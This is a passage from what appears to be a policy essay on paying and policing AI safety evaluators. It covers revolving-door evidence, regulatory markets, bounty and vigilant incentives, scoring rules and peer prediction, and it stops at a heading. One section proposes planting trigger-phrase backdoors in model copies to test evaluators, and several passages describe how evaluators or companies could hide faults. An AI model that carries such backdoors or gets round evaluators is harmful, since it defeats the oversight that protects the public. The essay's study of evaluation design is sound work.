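The company will keep its promise only if breaking it would cost more than the premium. De Chiara and Schwarz illustrate their results with G = 20, D = 30, q = 0.5, c = 0.5 and η = 0.8. Those that are sums of money can be read as millions of dollars. Suppose the company values a dollar in the next period at 90 cents today (a discount factor, δ, of 0.9).

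Half of the products are unsafe, and experts can hide the proof in a fifth of those cases. Silence therefore saves the company $20 million in one period out of ten, or $2 million a period on average. The company pays the premium, P, in six periods out of ten, because in the other four the expert reports a fault that was impossible to hide. Keeping the deal alive is worth 2 − 0.6P in each later period, and at this discount factor a dollar in every later period is worth $9 today. The company keeps its word if

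P ≤ 9 × (2 − 0.6P),

which means a premium of up to about $2.8 million. In general the limit is δq(1 − η)G / (1 − δqη). An expert needs only $0.5 million to make hiding worthwhile, so the promise is easily large enough.

If the company valued next period's dollar at only 20 cents, the largest believable premium would be about $430,000, and every expert would report honestly. The same is true at any value below about 23 cents. A company may value the future that little because it expects to go bankrupt or seldom meets the regulator. For example, if a dollar loses 10 percent of its value for each year of waiting, a company that faced an expert once every fifteen years would value a dollar at the next meeting at about 21 cents. Leading AI companies release new models much more often than that and could bring each one to the same few institutes, which makes their hints easier to believe.

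The promise is harder to keep when faults are rare, because the company must overpay many experts who had nothing to hide. If one product in ten were unsafe, the limit in the worked case would fall to about $390,000, too little to buy silence. But with $300 million at stake, as in the power-grid case, the limit would be $5.8 million.

De Chiara and Schwarz also consider a company that can enforce a secret bribe. It uses the bribe or the job, whichever is cheaper. In the worked case, it would choose the bribe only if more than 84 cents of each dollar reached the expert. A crackdown on bribes alone may therefore push companies towards job offers, and a ban on job offers may push them back to bribes.

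### Banning only the experts who found nothing

The principal could outbid the company by rewarding evidence, as in Laffont and Tirole's scheme. Here the reward would have to be about $2.3 million, the largest believable premium minus the cost of hiding. The principal could instead ban every former expert from the industry, but then companies would lose people who understand how oversight works. De Chiara and Schwarz prefer a conditional ban, under which only experts who reported a fault may take a job in the industry, so the company can no longer offer a job in return for silence. The ban has to cover the whole industry, or companies could take turns hiring one another's experts.

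The table gives society's average gain per product in the worked case, in millions of dollars. This gain depends on how much a former expert's knowledge adds to the company's profits.

| Policy | Expert adds $1 million | Expert adds $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Allow all moves and accept some hiding | 9.95 | 11.95 |
| Reward evidence, if each dollar paid costs society another dollar | 9.84 | 11.84 |
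| Reward evidence, if each dollar paid costs society 30 cents | 10.65 | 12.65 |
| Ban every expert | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Ban only experts who reported nothing | 10.50 | 11.50 |

The conditional ban always beats the blanket ban, but it does not always beat a reward. Where rewards are expensive and experts are very useful to industry, the best policy in the model is to tolerate some capture. That result depends on the damage being only 1.5 times the company's gain. If an unsafe product did $39 million of damage, which is still within the model's limits, the conditional ban would beat tolerance in both columns.

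A tester usually examines several models from the same company, so the rule must specify which reports count. De Chiara and Schwarz study an expert who makes two reports in sequence. If only the second counts, the company can try to buy silence on the first whenever it would be adverse. If only the first counts, the company can tempt only experts whose first report was adverse, because its offers no longer work on those who reported nothing. With the numbers above, the company has a chance to hide a fault in one case out of ten when only the second report counts and one out of twenty when only the first does, so early reports should count most.

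The conditional ban also motivates testers when finding faults takes effort, because a tester who wants an industry career must find something. This pressure would be dangerous if testers could fabricate faults, so De Chiara and Schwarz want other experts or a court to be able to review the evidence. The ban can also backfire. If testers' inside knowledge is very valuable to the company and safety measures are expensive, the company may spend less on safety so that more testers find faults and become available to hire. An AI company could do this by leaving a few easy faults in place.

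A larger drawback for AI is that a clean report is often correct. If one model in ten has a serious fault, the ban shuts out at least nine honest testers in ten. Many would refuse the testing job as a result. De Chiara and Schwarz suggest judging patent examiners by how a patent fares later. A similar rule could lift the ban on an AI tester once the model had been in wide use for a year without revealing a fault the tester should have caught. They also admit that some reports are neither clearly favourable nor clearly adverse, which is true of many reports on AI models.

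A cooling-off period, a set time when former officials may not work for companies they oversaw, is a milder form of ban. In the model, its length should also depend on the expert's report, with no wait for an expert who found a fault. A period of the wrong length can leave the company, the expert and the public worse off, and one length is unlikely to suit every agency. The United States already has a temporary, conditional ban for procurement officials, who may not take pay from a contractor for a period after awarding it a contract above a set value.

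### When a future job rewards toughness

Companies also hire former regulators for what they know. Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, argues that a regulator who studies the industry to get a job there also becomes better at regulating it, and may enforce the rules more aggressively to show off those skills. Che adds that even the prospect of colluding with a company can make a regulator monitor it harder, since the company has no reason to collude unless the regulator has evidence against it.

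Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, finds that the same memory of past conduct that sustains De Chiara and Schwarz's unspoken deal can also improve an industry's performance. A company has minimal incentive to invest when its managers' and regulators' terms end together. Staggered terms and the prospect of later jobs let each side reward the other's past conduct. De Chiara and Schwarz's model also contains a version of Che's argument. When nobody knows how able a new expert is, an expert who hides a fault loses a chance to prove their ability, so the company finds it harder to buy their silence.

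These theories disagree about what a future employer wants to see, so only evidence can settle which force is stronger in a given job.

### Patent examiners, analysts and securities lawyers

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. Its examiners decide applications with little effective checking, and the law firms that file for inventors hire many of them at much higher pay. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later employers. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. The office distributes work within each specialism almost at random, so examiners had little opportunity to pick out the strong applications. The gap remains in comparisons of the same examiner's decisions on different firms.

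Tabakovic and Wollmann give several reasons to think that patent examiners favoured future employers in the hope of a job, and not simply because they thought well of those firms. Examiners were also lenient towards other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, where they might well have applied. Leniency towards future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private hiring and 7.4 points in weak years. Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old universities, while those who stayed at the patent office did not. Patents granted to future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a sign that weaker inventions were getting through.

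Analysts at credit rating agencies are closer to private AI evaluators. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings and found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs, but not those of other firms. The effect was modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

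Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, reached a more favourable view of the revolving door after studying 24,406 ratings that 245 Moody's analysts issued between 2000 and 2009. She judged accuracy by how far a separate team at Moody's later had to correct each rating. Analysts one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank that sold the securities Moody's rated. Better analysts might get these jobs without working harder for them, so Kempf also tested whether the same analyst's accuracy changed with the chance of being hired, for instance when banks' demand for staff shifted. A one-standard-deviation rise in that chance improved accuracy by 38% to 44%. But optimism about a particular bank's deals also raised an analyst's odds of getting a job at that bank.

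Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, also seem to have gained by being tough. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Some 31% of them left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been the harsher prosecutors. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for such cases, rather than one with a middling number, was associated with 28% higher damages and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. Outcomes were weaker on some measures for lawyers based in Washington and for those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study covers only cases that the SEC chose to file, so it would miss a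 lawyer who favoured a future employer by never bringing charges.

US rules restrict senior federal staff after they leave if their salary is above a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, used the records of 22 million federal employees and found pay bunched just below the threshold at 33 agencies. By their estimate, about half of the staff there gave up pay, $6,400 on average, to avoid the restrictions. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and the bunching there began in 2014. Once the rule worsened their outside job prospects, SEC lawyers above the threshold stepped up their enforcement. This is strong evidence that the prospect of industry jobs had made them lenient, because the change came from a rule and not from their own career choices.

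These findings conflict less than they seem to, because some studies test whether people who leave for industry are tougher or more accurate on average, while others test whether they go easier on one particular employer. Both can be true of the same person. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patents granted by examiners who later left received 6% to 9% more citations than patents granted by their colleagues, except where a future or prospective employer was involved. Kempf found a similar split among analysts.

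The effect of a possible later job also depends on whether strictness hurts the future employer. When an SEC lawyer wins large damages, the defendant pays them, and the law firm that later hires the lawyer has seen a talented opponent at work. A patent examiner's strictness, by contrast, works against the firm that may later hire the examiner, because that firm wants the patent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise concludes that the merits of the revolving door vary between agencies. AI testing resembles the patent case because the likely employer is often the company whose release the report would delay. But testers can also impress that company's engineers by finding a fault that everyone else missed, provided the engineers learn who found it. Testers will therefore probably work hard in general but be tempted to go easy on the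 company they hope to join. Because there are so few leading AI companies, that company may account for a large share of a tester's work.

### Moves between AI companies and their overseers

Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now called CAISSI. Under her, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported when she left in February 2025. She is now Anthropic's Head of Beneficial Deployments, according to her Concordia profile, *Elizabeth Kelly*.

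Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic since December 2024, moved briefly in the other direction when the Commerce Department chose him to direct the centre in 2026. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising where he had worked. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's milder account, that it picked someone else while he was still going through the hiring process. His replacement, Chris Fall, came from the research nonprofit MITRE and resigned in July after about three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Leaders with such short tenures have to think about their next job almost from the start.

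Britain's AI Security Institute recruits openly from the companies whose models it studies. It lists Jade Leung, who used to lead OpenAI's governance team, as chief technology officer and Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind, as chief scientist. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he is leaving to start a nonprofit for alignment research, so not everyone who leaves goes back to a company. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, appointed Devin Kim, a former xAI leader, as its president (*CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*).

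Matt Clifford, who drafted the British government's AI action plan, joined Anthropic in 2026. AInauten's *Architekt der britischen AI-Strategie wechselt zu Anthropic* notes that he had left his unpaid Downing Street post a year earlier, after six months. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI* objects that the company has hired a lobbyist with the phone number of every senior official who matters. This objection concerns the access a former official brings to a company, which is a separate problem from officials being lenient while still in office.

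None of these moves shows that anyone went easy on a company. Finding out would mean comparing a tester's reports on a future employer with colleagues' reports on the same company, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did for patents.

The special US rule for senior federal staff is weaker than its reputation suggests. For one year after leaving, people above the salary threshold may not contact their former agency on matters that concern it, or represent or advise foreign entities. Violations can bring fines and up to five years in prison, but the rule still lets them take a job in the industry. *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, by the watchdog group POGO, points out that a former SEC enforcement chief could advise his new firm's clients behind the scenes from the first day. The rule does not cover junior testers below the threshold or any employees of private evaluators such as METR.

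Lengthening the restriction would probably achieve little. In Kalmenovitz and colleagues' simulations, a two-year rule reduces leniency by 0.5% and the supply of people willing to work in government by 0.13%. Doubling the chance of catching lenient regulators cuts leniency by 50%, but also shrinks the supply of staff by 4.1%, because a government job becomes less useful as a route to a better-paid one. AI institutes can hardly spare applicants. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Frazier and Chandar warn that AI companies are already drawing professors and students away from universities, along with the expertise that society needs to govern AI.

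Kempf favours a narrower ban, covering only companies whose products the analyst has recently rated, because it leaves analysts most of their reasons to do good work. But there are only a handful of leading AI companies, so a tester may soon have examined models from all of them, and the narrow ban would become a broad one. An earlier draft of *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2017) explains that in the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires rating agencies to disclose certain moves by analysts and to review the ratings those analysts gave their new employers. An AI institute could also have a second team rerun the tests a departing colleague ran on the new employer's models. Testers could then change jobs freely, knowing that someone would check their work.

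## Paying evaluators for what they find

Wages and job offers affect individual testers, but a government that relies on outside evaluators must also decide how to pay whole organisations. If it pays them only for the dangerous behaviour they catch, which may seem efficient, an evaluator good enough to deter companies from such behaviour will soon have nothing left to catch and so will not be paid.

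### Regulatory markets

In 2019 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a market in oversight (*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, 2020). Under their proposal, a government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators to achieve them. Every company in the field must hire one. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, checks the company and can impose fines. Companies may switch regulators, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency. They should not be able to compete on leniency, because a regulator that fails the government's tests can lose its licence.

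Clark and Hadfield hoped that profits would draw engineers and investment into oversight, where public budgets are small. The government would also watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. But they acknowledge that a private regulator might help clients cheat to win their business. The government therefore has to test the regulators, for example by auditing random samples of a bank's transactions or trying to hack drones that a regulator has approved. Their later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), adds that governments need enough expertise to judge outcomes, and that the threat of losing a licence must be realistic.

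In September 2026 California adopted parts of this idea in two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation that supported the bills, said they create a system in which the state sets outcomes and accredited experts verify them. However, the final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets criteria for choosing evaluators, not results that AI models must achieve, and does not require any company to hire an evaluator. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that from 2029, AB 1405 will allow only auditors on a state register to check AI companies' compliance systems. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) notes that Illinois had gone further in July by requiring annual independent audits of major developers.

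### How a good evaluator changes the race

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model how different payments would affect such a market. Each evaluator first chooses high or low quality. High quality requires better tools and staff, and leaves the evaluator with a net profit of r_h = −1 before any government payment, compared with r_l = 0 for low quality. Profits and payments are therefore measured in units of the extra cost of high quality. A high-quality evaluator catches an unsafe company with probability p_h = 0.6, and a low-quality one never does (p_l = 0). The government cannot tell the two apart, and paying every evaluator the same amount would not persuade any of them to improve.

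Companies see the evaluator's quality before deciding how to behave. Some always behave safely, some always behave unsafely, and others behave safely only when the evaluator is good.

The conditional strategy makes sense because the companies are racing. In the main worked case, a company that skips safety work is 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% risk of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Winning is worth 100 per period at the safe speed, and safety work costs 1. If both companies are safe, each wins half the time and earns 49 on average. If only one cuts corners, it wins and has a 40% chance of keeping 150, which averages 60, while its safe rival loses 1. If both cut corners, each earns 30 on average. So each company does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both were safe.

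A good evaluator reverses this. It catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and slows it to half the safe speed, so a company that is caught has a one-in-three chance of beating a safe rival. Against a safe rival, cutting corners now earns 44 (24 from the times the company escapes and 20 from the times it is caught), which is less than the 49 for staying safe. Against an unsafe rival, a safe company earns 39 and an unsafe one about 25 at most, so safety is now the better choice in both cases.

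Bova and colleagues use the term "dilemma zone" for the conditions under which companies cut corners but would jointly gain from being safe. If an unsafe company is s times as fast as a safe one, the zone covers disaster risks between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or roughly 33% to 78% when s = 1.5. Companies jointly gain more by racing when the risk is below this range, and they learn to be safe without an evaluator when it is above.

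### Why bounties fail

A bounty incentive pays an evaluator only for catching unsafe behaviour. A vigilant incentive is a regular payment that the government takes back if the evaluator misses unsafe behaviour. The table gives the evaluator's profit under each incentive when the payment, g, is 1.2.

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
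|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good evaluator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

If an evaluator facing conditional companies invests in quality, they all become safe, so it collects no bounty and earns r_h = −1. If it stays careless, the companies are unsafe, but it catches none of them and earns 0. Raising the bounty g makes no difference because g does not appear in the careful evaluator's profit. If careless evaluators occasionally caught an unsafe company, a larger bounty would make matters worse. It would raise their profit, r_l + g·p_l, while careful evaluators would still have no unsafe companies to catch.

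Bounties can encourage good work when companies are unsafe whatever the evaluator does. A careful evaluator then earns −1 + 0.6g, which is positive once g exceeds about 1.67. But evaluators keep investing in good work only until companies begin to respond to it.

Bova and colleagues simulated the long-run effects with 50 evaluators and 50 companies that mostly copy more successful peers and occasionally try something new. Under bounties, almost all evaluators end up careless, and companies in the dilemma zone are as unsafe as they would be with no evaluators. The evaluators stay in business and give what the paper calls "a false impression of safety".

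The $3 million reward for proof of the power-grid fault has the same weakness. If good testing leads companies to fix faults beforehand and the chance of finding one falls from one in ten to one in fifty, a $100,000 search earns only $60,000 on average, so the evaluator stops looking. This problem does not arise in Laffont and Tirole's model because the firm cannot change the facts that the agency looks for. In practice the problem is milder than Bova and colleagues suggest, since even careful companies make mistakes that an evaluator can find.

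A ranking that gives most credit to evaluators who expose unsafe companies also works as a bounty if it determines who gets the next contract. So does De Chiara and Schwarz's ban on industry jobs for experts who reported nothing. The journal version of the model, *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), which renames bounties "Adversarial Incentives", makes an exception for companies' own bug bounties, which are prizes for outsiders who report security flaws. The company offers the prize and nobody punishes it for the flaw, so it has little reason to resist the search. If a regulator began to penalise companies for what such a programme found, the prizes would become bounties in the model's sense. Any bounty also tempts evaluators to exaggerate what they find or to threaten to do so, as the enforcers do in Polinsky and Shavell's model.

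### Paying for a deterrent

A vigilant incentive treats the evaluator more like a night guard, who draws a salary even if no burglar comes. When conditional companies face a careful evaluator, they are safe, there is nothing to miss, and the evaluator earns r_h + g. When they face a careless one, they are unsafe. The careless evaluator then keeps the payment only if it catches both of the companies racing each other, which happens with probability p_l². Quality pays if

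r_h + g > r_l + g·p_l²,

which rearranges to

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²).

With r_l = 0, r_h = −1 and p_l = 0, the payment has to be more than 1, the extra cost of careful work. The payment of 1.2 in the worked case leaves a careful evaluator with a profit of 0.2 and a careless one with nothing. If careless evaluators caught half of the unsafe companies, they would keep the payment more often, so it would have to exceed 1.33.

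The condition holds only if companies respond to the evaluator. If both companies are unsafe whatever the evaluator does, a careful evaluator keeps the payment only when it catches both, which happens with probability 0.6² = 0.36. It then earns −1 + 1.2 × 0.36, or about −0.57, on average. A careless evaluator earns 0, so evaluators choose to be careless unless the payment is more than 1/0.36, or about 2.8. Evaluators also do better by being careless when companies are safe regardless, because they collect the full 1.2 at no cost.

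In the simulations, high-quality evaluators facing conditional companies become the most common combination in the dilemma zone. Sometimes so many companies drift into always being safe that evaluators grow complacent, and unsafe companies then return. The result holds with faster or slower copying, though slow copying weakens it. Reducing the number of evaluators from fifty to ten changes nothing. With only ten AI companies, however, behaviour becomes more erratic and fewer evaluators choose quality where society needs it. That is a serious limitation for AI, where a handful of companies build the leading models. Clark and Hadfield also doubt that two or three companies could sustain a competitive market of private regulators.

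California's law fits vigilant incentives better than bounties. Under SB 813, an evaluator may charge the company a market rate but may not accept any payment that depends on the results. Read literally, this rules out a bounty for finding faults as well as a bonus for a clean report. The state can withdraw an evaluator's official status, and the evaluator would then lose the fees that the status attracts. The grounds the state must consider include misleading audit reports, failure to follow proper standards and conduct that casts doubt on the evaluator's competence, but they do not include missing a serious fault in itself.

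### Welfare and over-regulation

Compared with having no evaluators, vigilant incentives improve welfare in the dilemma zone. They reduce it slightly elsewhere because some evaluators slow down companies that society would prefer to let race, which Bova and colleagues call over-regulation. Average welfare across a wide range of risks and speeds jumps once g exceeds 1, but falls if g is too high. A detection rate of about 0.6 works best in their main case, since a higher rate makes companies act safely even where, in the model, speed would be better for society.

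They also compare the market with a government agency that always tests at high quality and catches just as many unsafe companies. Unlike the market, the agency eliminates unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, but it causes far more over-regulation outside it. The market does better overall because its evaluators give up where they cannot change companies' behaviour. The assumption that the agency never loses interest is generous, because pay and job offers can influence officials.

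The case against over-regulation depends on what counts as harm. In the basic model, a disaster hurts only the company that causes it, and society's welfare is the sum of the companies' gains. Bova and colleagues give a purely illustrative example of language models with a disaster risk of about 50% and a fourfold speed advantage from skipping safety work. That risk is below the dilemma zone, which runs from 75% to about 92% at that speed, so under the basic model, it is better to let companies race despite a roughly even chance of disaster.

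Bova and colleagues recognise the problem and add harm to outsiders to their model. When that harm equals 20% of society's benefit from getting the technology early, evaluators are valuable in many more situations. When the harm is large enough, over-regulation hardly matters and higher payments become worthwhile. A failure like the one in the power-grid example would mostly hurt people outside the company, so the version of the model that includes this harm is the better guide.

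### If companies cannot see the evaluator's quality

Vigilant incentives have an advantage over bounties only because companies observe the evaluator's quality before they act. If quality is hidden, the bounty is the stronger incentive. Improving quality then doesn't change how companies behave, so the evaluator benefits only when there is unsafe behavior to catch. If both companies in a race are unsafe in a fraction x of cases, the evaluator's gain from improving is 0.6gx − 1 under a bounty and 0.36gx − 1 under a vigilant incentive. At g = 1.2, both are negative even if every company is unsafe. At g = 5, the bounty motivates careful work when more than a third of companies are unsafe, while the vigilant incentive does so only above 56%.

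AI companies can probably judge an evaluator's quality fairly well, because they answer its questions, meet its staff and see how much access it requests. They may also pay for its computing. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that one METR investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models, on credits that OpenAI paid for. A company that sees such a bill has a good idea of how hard the evaluator is working. But the company needs to know this months earlier, when it is deciding how much safety work to do, so an evaluator's reputation matters more than its effort during the evaluation. SB 813 may help by requiring approved evaluators to report their methods to the state every year. Evaluators should keep the exact tests private, or companies could prepare for those and neglect the rest.

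### If misses come to light late or never

The model also assumes that the government always discovers when an evaluator has missed something. If the government discovers a miss only with probability d, a careless evaluator that catches nobody keeps the payment with probability 1 − d. With the worked case's other numbers, careful work is more profitable if −1 + g > (1 − d)g, or g > 1/d. The table converts this threshold into dollars, using METR's $400,000 as a rough figure for the extra cost of careful work.

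| Chance that the government discovers a miss | Minimum payment in the model | Minimum payment in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | $400,000 |
| 50% | 2 | $800,000 |
| 10% | 10 | $4 million |
| 1% | 100 | $40 million |

At 1.2, the payment works only if the government discovers at least five misses in six. Delay weakens it further. If the government discovers every miss but takes five years, and a dollar loses 10% of its value for each year of waiting, having to repay a dollar is equivalent to losing 59 cents today. The payment must then exceed 1.7, and the evaluator must still exist to return it. A government could avoid that last problem by holding the money for the five years, as with the bond or pension for an individual tester.

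A fine on top of the lost payment can also make up for poor detection. Bova et al. find that a large enough penalty for failing to prevent a disaster eliminates careless evaluation except where risks are very low. With a 10% chance of discovery and a payment of 1.2, the fine would have to be about 8.8, or $3.5 million at METR's figure. But careful evaluators in the model still miss 40% of unsafe companies, so they may stay out of the market unless they can prove that they did everything reasonable.

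### If the evaluator and the company collude

Bova and colleagues leave collusion out of the model, and acknowledge that a company's rewards for approval might outweigh anything the government offers. This could easily happen in the power-grid example, where the company's favours are worth $3 million to the evaluator. If the government discovers 10% of misses, a $4 million payment makes careful testing worthwhile. But an evaluator that finds the fault and hides it risks only a 10% chance of losing that $4 million, or $400,000 on average. The payment would have to reach $30 million to make concealment unattractive.

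Adding a reward for evidence would be cheaper. With the $4 million payment in place, a reward of $2.6 million raises the evaluator's expected loss from hiding the fault to $3 million. Bova et al. find that giving 20% of the incentive as a bounty destroys the market's benefits, while 10% only weakens them a little, but their bounty comes out of a fixed budget. Taking 20% from 1.2 leaves a vigilant payment of 0.96, just below the minimum of 1, while taking 10% leaves 1.08. In the model, the harm comes from reducing the vigilant payment, so a bounty on top of an adequate payment should not cause it, though evaluators would still be tempted to exaggerate.

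Bova and colleagues argue that a market with many evaluators is harder to capture than a single agency, because a company would have to collude with most of them. Clark and Hadfield add that evaluators may expose rivals who cheat. California's AB 1405 tries to limit the favours companies can offer auditors. According to CalMatters, it forbids auditors to negotiate for or accept a job with a company while auditing it, and those who do can lose their registration. The rule might not prevent an unspoken promise of a job after the audit.

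### Paying for accurate forecasts

So far, the evaluator has either caught a company or missed it, but much of what an evaluator learns is probabilistic. An evaluator may believe, for instance, that outsiders have a 20% chance of breaking a model's safeguards within a year. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting exactly what they believe.

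The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose the tester receives $100,000 minus $100,000 times the score. The table shows the payment a tester can expect if they believe the event has a 20% chance of happening.

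| Forecast | Score if the safeguards fail | Score if they hold | Average score | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.1825 | $81,750 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | $84,000 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | $75,000 |

For a true belief q and a forecast f, the average score is q(1 − q) + (f − q)². The tester cannot change the first term by misreporting, and the second is zero only for an honest forecast. But with a $100,000 stake, a tester who shades the forecast from 20% to 5% to please the company loses only $2,250 on average. The stake would have to be about $22 million for that loss to outweigh a $500,000 side payment.

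The first term also shows how much the rule pays for investigation. A test that settled the question would cut the average score from 0.16 to 0, so it would be worth $16,000 to the tester. If the chance of the event were one in a thousand, the same test would be worth about $100. A tester who believed the risk was one in a hundred but reported one in a thousand would lose only about $8. The score therefore gives testers almost no reason to investigate the rarest and worst outcomes thoroughly or to report their risks honestly.

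A long record doesn't help much either. Suppose an evaluator certifies 20 models and puts the risk of disaster at one in a thousand for each. If that estimate is right, the chance that none of them causes a disaster is 98%. If the true risk is ten times higher, the chance is still 82%. Nobody could tell from 20 releases without a disaster whether the evaluator was careful. Scoring rules can punish confident mistakes more severely, but the evaluator still loses money only after a disaster, and may not have enough to pay the penalty.

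A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If an evaluator warns that a model's safeguards have a 90% chance of failing and the company fixes the fault, the safeguards hold and the evaluator scores badly for a useful warning. It is better to score forecasts about the exact version under test, such as whether a second team can break its safeguards within a hundred hours. This also produces an answer in weeks.

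### Paying for reports that predict other reports

When no outcome will settle a question, the body can compare evaluators with one another. Peer prediction pays an evaluator according to how well its report predicts what another evaluator reports about the same model. Suppose 20% of models have a serious fault, and each evaluator's tests raise an alarm for 80% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones. Overall, a test raises an alarm 24% of the time. If one evaluator's test raises an alarm, the other's has a 57% chance of doing so too. If the first raises no alarm, that chance is 14%.

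The body uses each evaluator's report to forecast whether the other will report an alarm. The forecast is 57% if the evaluator reported an alarm and 14% if it didn't. The body then compares the forecast with the other evaluator's report using the Brier score, where lower is better, so nobody needs to know whether the model was faulty. An evaluator whose test raised an alarm expects a score of about 0.25 if it reports the alarm and 0.43 if it doesn't. Each evaluator therefore does best by being honest, provided it expects the other to be honest.

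The evaluators can do even better by not testing at all. If both always report that they found nothing, each gets a score of about 0.02, which is better than the 0.15 that honest evaluators average. They do not need to conspire, because a clean report is the obvious one to agree on and the one companies want.

One remedy is to pay evaluators only for agreement beyond what would occur anyway. In this example, two honest evaluators agree on 79% of the models they both test. Their reports on two different models match 64% of the time, so the body could pay them for the 15-point difference. Evaluators who always report finding nothing agree 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. This method works best with many similar cases, but there are few leading AI models, and each differs from the last. It also cannot detect a blind spot that all the evaluators share, or a habit of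 copying the company's own safety report.

### Planting faults and repeating tests

The body can get better evidence by planting some of the flaws itself. For example, it could train a copy of a model to give dangerous help whenever a request contains a particular phrase, then see whether the evaluator notices. Clark and Hadfield propose something similar, that governments try to defeat a private regulator's procedures, though their examples involve banks and drones.

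Suppose the body plants ten faults across several models. A careful evaluator finds each with a probability of 60% and a careless one with a probability of 20%. If the pass mark is four, the careful evaluator passes about 95% of the time and the careless one 12%. Let the evaluator keep its payment only if it passes. Quality then pays if

−1 + 0.945g > 0.121g,

which means a payment of just over 1.2, or about $485,000 at METR's figure. Relying on the discovery of real misses would take $40 million if only 1% of them came to light.

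Unlike vigilant incentives, planted faults also give the evaluator a reason to stay careful both when companies are all safe and when they are all unsafe, because its result does not depend on how they behave. Bova and colleagues would count some of this continued care as over-regulation, but a government should want it when a disaster would mostly hurt outsiders.

The evaluator must not be able to tell planted faults from real ones, so that any fault it hides might be a plant. Otherwise it could report every plant and still hide a real fault as a favour to the company. But the company's engineers know which faults are their own and could tell a friendly evaluator. The body would therefore need its own staff to prepare the copies without telling the company's release team, and this would require deep access to the model and strict security.

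Planted faults must also resemble the faults that matter. Bova et al. raise this concern about judging auditors by how well they spot minor violations when real incidents are rare. The methods that find small problems must overlap with those that find dangerous ones. An evaluator may become very good at finding trigger phrases but remain poor at noticing that a model can plan an attack. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) observes that tests that reliably measure what assessors want are still notoriously difficult to build. The same difficulty applies to tests of the assessors.

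Repeat tests don't require artificial faults. A second team re-examines a random selection of real models, as environmental regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat did with pollution readings when they paid auditors a bonus for accuracy. If the second team checks one release in five and finds 60% of the faults that the evaluator missed or hid, the chance of discovering a miss is 12%. The vigilant payment must then exceed 8.3, or about $3.3 million. Checking half of releases lowers this minimum to $1.3 million, at an average cost of $200,000 per release if each repeat test costs $400,000. The government recovers much of that cost through lower payments. However, the second team will miss the same faults as the evaluator if both use the same methods.

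## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A repeat test can expose careless work, but the company under review has often already influenced the result by choosing who does the first test. In an auditee-pays arrangement, a company picks its own evaluator, pays the fee and may hire a different one the next year. Financial audits, food safety checks and many environmental audits work this way. According to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*, AI evaluators are generally funded by a mix of donations and payments from AI companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology expects outside assessment to involve fewer conflicts of interest than a company's review of itself. The size of that difference depends on how much the outside evaluator needs the company's business.

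### Repeat business, shopping and price

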